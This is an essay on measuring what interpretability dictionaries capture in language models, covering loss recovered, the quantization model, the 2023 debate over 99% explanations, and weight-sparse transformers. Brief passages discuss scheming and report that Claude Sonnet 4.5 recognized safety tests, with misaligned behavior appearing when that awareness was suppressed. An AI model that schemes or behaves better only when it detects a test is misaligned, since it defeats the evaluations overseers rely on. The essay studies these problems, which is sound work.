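Non-specialist text can also be unfamiliar to a dictionary. Among several types of text, the published dictionaries for Gemma 2 add the least loss on mathematics problems, which are highly formulaic, and the most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. These dictionaries were trained on mainly English text. Dictionaries can also lack latents for ordinary behavior. O'Neill and colleagues cite research in which dictionaries trained on general text had no latent for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on chat data did. A test on general text could therefore show a small extra loss even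 if the dictionary missed the concepts behind a chatbot's refusals.

Training a dictionary on one subject repairs some of the damage. The medical dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues trained recovered more of the loss than general ones, across the sizes and sparsity levels they compared. The training text contained about 195,000 questions, 183,000 of them from one collection of entrance exam questions. To illustrate the difference, they chose examples such as latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear from the medical dictionaries, and latents for the word "often" and for forms of "get" from a general dictionary run on the same text.

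The medical dictionaries had an advantage because they learned from the same kind of text as the test. They could have improved partly by learning how exam questions are written, although O'Neill and colleagues gave all the questions the same format to limit this. The comparison also doesn't show whether Gemma answers more medical questions correctly with a medical dictionary in place.

Researchers have made a similar comparison with school and college textbooks, using between 1 million and 10 million tokens per subject. They started with a general dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2B and tried three ways of improving it for subjects such as biology, physics and economics:

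- fine-tuning the general dictionary on the textbooks
- replacing it with a smaller dictionary trained only on the textbooks
- keeping it and training a small extra dictionary on its errors

Fine-tuning and replacement tended to recover slightly more of the lost performance than the extra dictionary, whatever the subject. But the fine-tuned latents were nearly identical to the original ones and had the same interpretations. Fine-tuning seems to have lowered the loss by adjusting many general latents slightly rather than by adding latents for concepts in physics or biology. The extra dictionary's latents were rarer and less similar to the general ones. In a blind comparison, raters also judged its mathematics and biology latents more specific to the subject than those of the replacement dictionary.

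Lower loss on physics text is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has gained latents for physics concepts. The extra dictionary could be the better choice for a run that uses only labeled latents, despite its slightly higher loss, because its latents may be easier to label in terms of physics. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### The quantization model

One theory of scaling gives a reason to expect the rarest skills to disappear first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, which it either has or lacks. Each token needs one skill. The skill of rank $k$, counting from the most common, is needed with probability

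$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A model learns the most common skills first, because they reduce the average loss the most. Let the loss be $E$ on tokens whose skill the model has and $E + g$ on the others. After the model has learned $n$ skills, its average loss is

$$L_n = E + g\sum_{k>n}p_k \;\approx\; E + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The average falls smoothly as a power law even though each skill appears all at once. If a model's size limits how many skills it can hold, this produces a scaling law in the number of parameters.

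Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of many small logic tasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a particular size, but on others it fell gradually, perhaps because those tokens depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens by how they would change a small model's weights in training. Some groups looked like recognizable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes roughly followed a power law, as the theory predicts, but the researchers describe this result as tentative.

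The theory shows how little the average reveals about the number of skills lost. Suppose the untouched model in the invented example has an irreducible loss of 2.70 nats, a missing skill costs 3 nats, and $\alpha = 0.3$. Its loss of 3.00 nats then means that it lacks the necessary skill on 10% of tokens and has about 1,240 skills. Splicing adds 0.12 nats, so the model now lacks the skill on 14% of tokens. This could happen in very different ways:

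| Skills lost | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| The rarest ones | 840 |
| A random selection | 55 |
| The fourth most common one | 1 |

An ordinary smaller model with the same loss would be in the first row, lacking about two-thirds of the larger model's skills, all of them rare. A spliced model could be in any row. The first row is plausible because dictionary training also favors common patterns. But a dictionary can distort something the model needs constantly, and then the loss rises without any rare skill disappearing.

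*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers an alternative to the idea that small models lack whole skills. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. Wider models have less overlap. In their artificial model, when the overlap is strong, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the width for many distributions of feature frequency. They found the same relationship in several families of open language models. On this account, a smaller model can represent many of the same features as a larger one but with more interference, so more of its extra loss could consist of small errors on many tokens.

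The two theories could both be partly right, since Pythia's predictions improved suddenly on some tokens and gradually on others. Pythia would also be well suited to testing how splicing compares with using a smaller model. The test would splice a dictionary into a large Pythia model, find a smaller one with the same average loss, and compare their losses token by token. If both fail on the same rare facts and calculations, the smaller model is a good guide to what splicing removes. If they fail on different tokens, equal average loss is a poor indicator of which abilities remain.

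## How much of a model's capability can nameable features be credited with?

With a dictionary spliced in, GPT-4 had about the same loss as a model trained with 10% of the compute. This doesn't mean that nameable features carry 10% of GPT-4's capability, and more precise measurement would not fix most of the problems with that inference.

### Why 10% of the compute is not 10% of the capability

Capability is not proportional to training compute. In the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt said that GPT-4 solved roughly 50% of interview-level problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved roughly 20%. By this measure, GPT-3.5 has about 40% of GPT-4's ability, but Greenblatt estimated that it has about 98% when measured by loss recovered. GPT-3.5's share of GPT-4's training compute need not match either figure. The result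 also depends on the test's difficulty, since the two models might tie on an easier test and GPT-3.5 might score zero on a harder one.

Compute-equivalent fractions also don't sum the way shares of capability should. In the invented example, the labeled latents alone give a loss of 3.30 nats, which converts to 1% of the compute. Suppose the unlabeled latents alone give 3.50 nats, or 0.14%, and both sets together give 3.12 nats, or 11%. We could credit the labeled latents with 1%, their result alone, or with nearly all of the 11%, because deleting them leaves only 0.14%. Both calculations are correct, so "carry 10% of the capability" is ambiguous.

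Much of the remaining performance comes from parts of the model that the test doesn't change. Deleting the output of an unimportant MLP left the invented model with 43% of its compute. A dictionary with no latents would get the same 43%, so features can't be credited with it. This can't happen in the residual stream, because all the information about the text passes through it. But even there, labels describe only the information at one point and leave out the computation before and after it. Suppose GPT-4 has already multiplied 17 by 23 when it reaches the site, and a latent is active because the answer is 391. A perfect label would name the answer without explaining how the earlier layers calculated it. Close to the output, latents might correspond to the words the model is about to produce. Those latents would be easy to label and would preserve the loss, but would explain very little.

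The spliced GPT-4 may also have different abilities from the smaller model with the same average loss. The figure covers damage at only one layer. Running every layer on dictionary latents would probably do far more damage, judging by the runs with several dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B.

Finally, GPT-4's dictionary kept all of its latents, whether or not anyone could name them.

### When the figure is a ceiling

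The 10% can still serve as an upper limit on what the labeled latents in that dictionary achieve. They are a subset of its latents, and deleting the others normally raises the loss. Let $\hat{x}$ be the full reconstruction and $\hat{x}_L$ the reconstruction from labeled latents, with compute-equivalent fractions $f$ and $f_L$. Then

$$\text{CE}(\hat{x}_L) \ge \text{CE}(\hat{x}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f_L \le f$$

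If this condition holds, a labeled-only run of GPT-4 would perform no better than a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, however strict or lenient the test for labels is. There is no lower limit, so the figure could be 9% or almost zero.

Deleting latents can sometimes lower the loss. Ordinary dictionary training minimizes the distance between the reconstruction and the activation, not the downstream loss, so some latents might make predictions worse. On text unlike the model's training data, deleting information can also improve predictions by accident, as it did at one attention site in Gemma-7B. A tester could check for this by deleting random sets of latents and seeing whether the loss ever falls.

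Even if the condition holds, the ceiling applies only to the same dictionary, text and model weights. End-to-end training removed 57% of the extra loss at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. An improvement of that size would raise the hypothetical spliced run from 11% of the compute to about 35%, and the new dictionary's labeled latents could then exceed the old ceiling. Adapting the later layers to the labeled latents could have the same effect. The 10% figure is therefore not a limit on all the nameable features in GPT-4.

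Simulated latents can also raise performance above the ceiling by adding information that the model lacks. Suppose a latent's label is "the next word is a city". A simulator that predicts text better than the original model may also be better at predicting when a city is coming, so the model could do better with simulated latents than with its own. Using a simulator weaker than the model under study would reduce this risk, as would excluding labels that refer to upcoming text.

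### The 2023 argument over 99%

Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Nanda disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation from mechanistic interpretability must preserve to be useful for safety. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithms from its internal parts. Labeled latents could be part of such an explanation.

Shlegeris suggested that the standard might be "many nines of reliability" instead of better than 50%. Greenblatt gave the 99% figure as napkin math for large models, based on his 98% estimate for GPT-3.5, which he said he should double-check. The table applies these thresholds to the invented model, using mean ablation as the baseline.

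| Loss recovered | Extra loss (nats per token) | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.08 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 43% |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 92% |

On this curve, an explanation that recovers 99% of the loss still loses what the model gained from the last doubling of its training compute. OpenAI's result for GPT-4, published about six months after the dialogue, suggests that Greenblatt's estimate was reasonable. Recovering 98.2% of the loss corresponded to a tenfold cut in training compute, and OpenAI used zero ablation as its baseline, which gives higher percentages than Greenblatt's token frequencies.

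Greenblatt worried about what the unexplained part might contain, because an explanation that covers 90% of performance might cover only abilities that pose no safety concern. It might also cover some of what is new in GPT-4, but the percentage couldn't show whether it did. He thought the problem was especially serious for ruling out scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing other goals.

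Explanations at the time were far from 99%, even for single components. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier, they make "Smith" more likely after the next "Mary". Shlegeris thought that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of these heads. When Nanda asked whether replacing them with a simple program would then recover 1% of the loss, Shlegeris said it might recover 10–20%. Greenblatt agreed, based on earlier experiments.

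Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words inappropriately. Restricting the head to this kind of behavior preserved 77% of its effect on the loss, but restricting it to match a more specific account preserved only 30–40%. Shlegeris replied that 30–40% was not a complete explanation.

Nanda doubted that explanations need to be anywhere near 99% complete, and thought it might be enough to understand an important part of a mechanism, or just the gist. Greenblatt considered several versions of this hope. In one, researchers would explain only the components that matter for safety, but he thought this would be very hard to do well without understanding the rest.

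Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but questioned what it implied. Citing the quantization model, he thought much of the safety-relevant difference came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from slightly better predictions everywhere. Shlegeris proposed testing this by adding an explanation taken from a large model to a small one, then checking whether it closed 80% of the gap on a task where the large model is much better. He and Greenblatt both expected the attempt to fail.

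In the comments, Arthur Conmy also argued that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge explanations on specific tasks. Greenblatt agreed in principle. He said that if GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on a task, explaining 80% of GPT-4's performance would reveal something GPT-3.5 lacks. But he expected preserving 80% of task performance to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text.

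Nanda also argued that ablation itself does harm, because it can change the overall scale of the activations or remove one component while leaving another that normally cancels it. Shlegeris didn't see why the error wouldn't just mean that the explanation was wrong in some important way. Greenblatt was more open to the objection and suggested retraining the rest of the model, or fitting a linear map on top of the explanation, to avoid penalizing it for these side effects.

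The two sides were closer than the 99% figure suggests. Nanda accepted that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would require something like 99.9%, and said it would be very bad if the unexplained part contained a genuinely different algorithm. Shlegeris thought there was probably no single threshold for this kind of safety argument, since the evidence that a model is safe would depend on how much researchers had explained. Greenblatt doubted that even a 100% explanation in the form of a huge program would rule out scheming, because the program's parts might interact in unforeseen ways.

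### How the arguments have held up

Chen and colleagues later tried something close to Greenblatt's suggestion. They adapted the layers after a dictionary, which closed 30–55% of the gap in loss. So Nanda was probably right that part of the damage comes from how the test disturbs the model. But much of the gap remained, and there is direct evidence that the error terms, which hold what the dictionary leaves unexplained, contain useful information. Swapping them between sentences could make Gemma-2 2B favor the wrong verb form.

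It is still unclear whether the gap is concentrated in a few crucial places, as in Nanda's account. The loss that Chen and colleagues repaired was mostly spread thinly over many tokens, which doesn't fit that account well, but the loss they didn't repair may be more concentrated.

Nanda's view has changed considerably. In an interview recorded in July 2025, he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because too much would remain unexplained. This is close to Greenblatt's position in 2023. However, Nanda doesn't think any other method can give that guarantee either, and he still expects interpretability to be useful for safety.

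In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the Google DeepMind team he leads had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering. One reason was that the error in dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that recovered more of the loss, but it was unclear what a smaller but nonzero error meant. Compute-equivalent fractions partly solve this problem by expressing the error in a familiar unit, though they don't show what a dictionary is useful for.

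The team now prefers to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic's safety tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior but had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this ability by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked at least as well as dictionary latents.

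This supports Nanda's earlier claim that partial understanding can be useful. But a single direction for "this is a test" explains almost none of the model's performance on ordinary text, so its usefulness isn't evidence that nameable features explain a large share of that performance. The pragmatic approach also resembles Shlegeris's advice in the dialogue to show that a method helps with some task and gets better at it over time.

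In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that dictionaries are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding models. One of the measures of progress Gao favors is the simulated run, in which explanations pass only if the model gets no worse. Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest available measures, and that the field should start with weaker ones and work up. In the Pythia experiment, simulating every latent did about as much damage as deleting the layer's output, which fits this assessment. One reader objected that full human understanding is unattainable because models absorb more of the world's detail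 than any person could hold.

### Unlabeled, too coarsely labeled, or not nameable

If people can't hold all the detail in a model, some of its features may have no name that would make sense to them. But a feature can also go unexplained for more ordinary reasons:

| Reason | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet labeled | A latent with a clear pattern that the explainer missed | A better explainer or more examples |
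| Labeled too coarsely | "French text", for a latent active on only some French text | A more specific label |
| Not nameable by people | A latent for a pattern that people have no concept for | Teaching people the concept, if they can learn it |

The French example comes from the 2023 dialogue, in which Nanda cited a neuron that is active on French text as evidence that models have understandable structure. Shlegeris replied that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens only in French. Greenblatt added that a model probably has many such neurons, which can't all be doing the same thing. If someone predicted the neuron's activation from the label "French" and subtracted the prediction from the true value, the remainder would probably contain much of what makes the neuron useful. Nanda agreed that there were several French neurons and that some mattered far more than others.

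A concept with no existing name may still be teachable. In a study Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, researchers led by Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a chess system that plays better than any human. They found positions that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, then used such positions to teach the grandmasters a concept successfully. Nanda knew of no other example and pointed out that chess is easier than many fields.

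We can't tell from the loss why a latent has no passing label, because the later layers in a labeled-only run receive the same vector whatever the reason. In the invented example, the unlabeled latents account for 0.18 nats. The loss would be 3.30 nats whether all of that was due to an explainer that got too few examples or to concepts that people don't have.

Coarse labels that pass the test raise the loss only in a simulated run, where the increase is mixed with the effects of the simulator's mistakes and any scaling errors.

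Repeating the run with better labels would be more informative. If a stronger explainer lowers the loss, some labels must have been missing or inaccurate. If the same explainer lowers it by writing 100 words per label instead of ten, the short labels were probably too coarse. If neither helps, the latents may not be nameable, but this wouldn't prove it, because a future explainer might still find good labels for them.

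In the comments on the dialogue, Rohin Shah and John Wentworth agreed that existing methods couldn't explain 99% of the loss with a small number of parts, but disagreed about why. Shah guessed that the models themselves are messy, so better methods would not remove the shortfall. Wentworth thought the methods were still primitive.

Researchers can also accurately label something the model doesn't use. Lucius Bushnaq illustrated this with an imaginary model that draws animals. Its early layers turn the request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever these numbers describe. A dictionary trained on the later layers might find a latent for "giraffe". The label could be accurate and the reconstruction good, even though those layers use only the 50 numbers, none of which stands for "giraffe". Given suitable numbers, they could also draw a unicorn,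 which the dictionary might have no latent for.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different because they can do a huge number of tasks but do only about one at a time. A dictionary doesn't have room for a separate latent for every animal in every task, so it may learn the more general variables that the model uses. Measuring loss can't show whether this happens either, because "giraffe" and the 50 numbers could reconstruct the same activation. Researchers would have to trace how the later layers use that activation, which is difficult when every part of the model connects to thousands of others.

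### Models trained to be easier to read

OpenAI has tried to make this tracing easier by training models with far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections.

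The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other small units, and the connections between them) that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average over the training data. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

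The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in full. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and the complete model did. Successful predictions are evidence that the description matches what the model does, which a low loss alone can't provide.

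For a model with a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and use, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

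The loss of performance therefore means something different than it does in a splicing test. GPT-4 still has the abilities that its dictionary fails to capture, whereas a weight-sparse model never learns some of the abilities that an ordinary model would gain from the same training. The sparse model's higher loss could also be converted into a compute-equivalent fraction, by finding how little compute an ordinary model would need to match it. But this fraction would measure how much performance was given up to make the model easier to read, not how much of the model people understand. Two sparse models could both score 1%, even if researchers had explained one completely and the other hardly at all.

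So far, people have explained only a small part of these models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues interpreted the circuits for three tasks by hand. They chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Leo Gao notes that randomly selected neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. Even in a sparse model trained on code, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable rules for only 15% of the weights, though that was a far larger share than in Pythia-70M.

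Sparse models may eventually help explain ordinary ones. In preliminary work, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model at every layer. They trained the sparse model so that switching between the two models partway through would still give predictions close to the ordinary model's. If this works for larger models, researchers could replace more and more of an ordinary model's layers with readable ones and measure the extra loss at each step.
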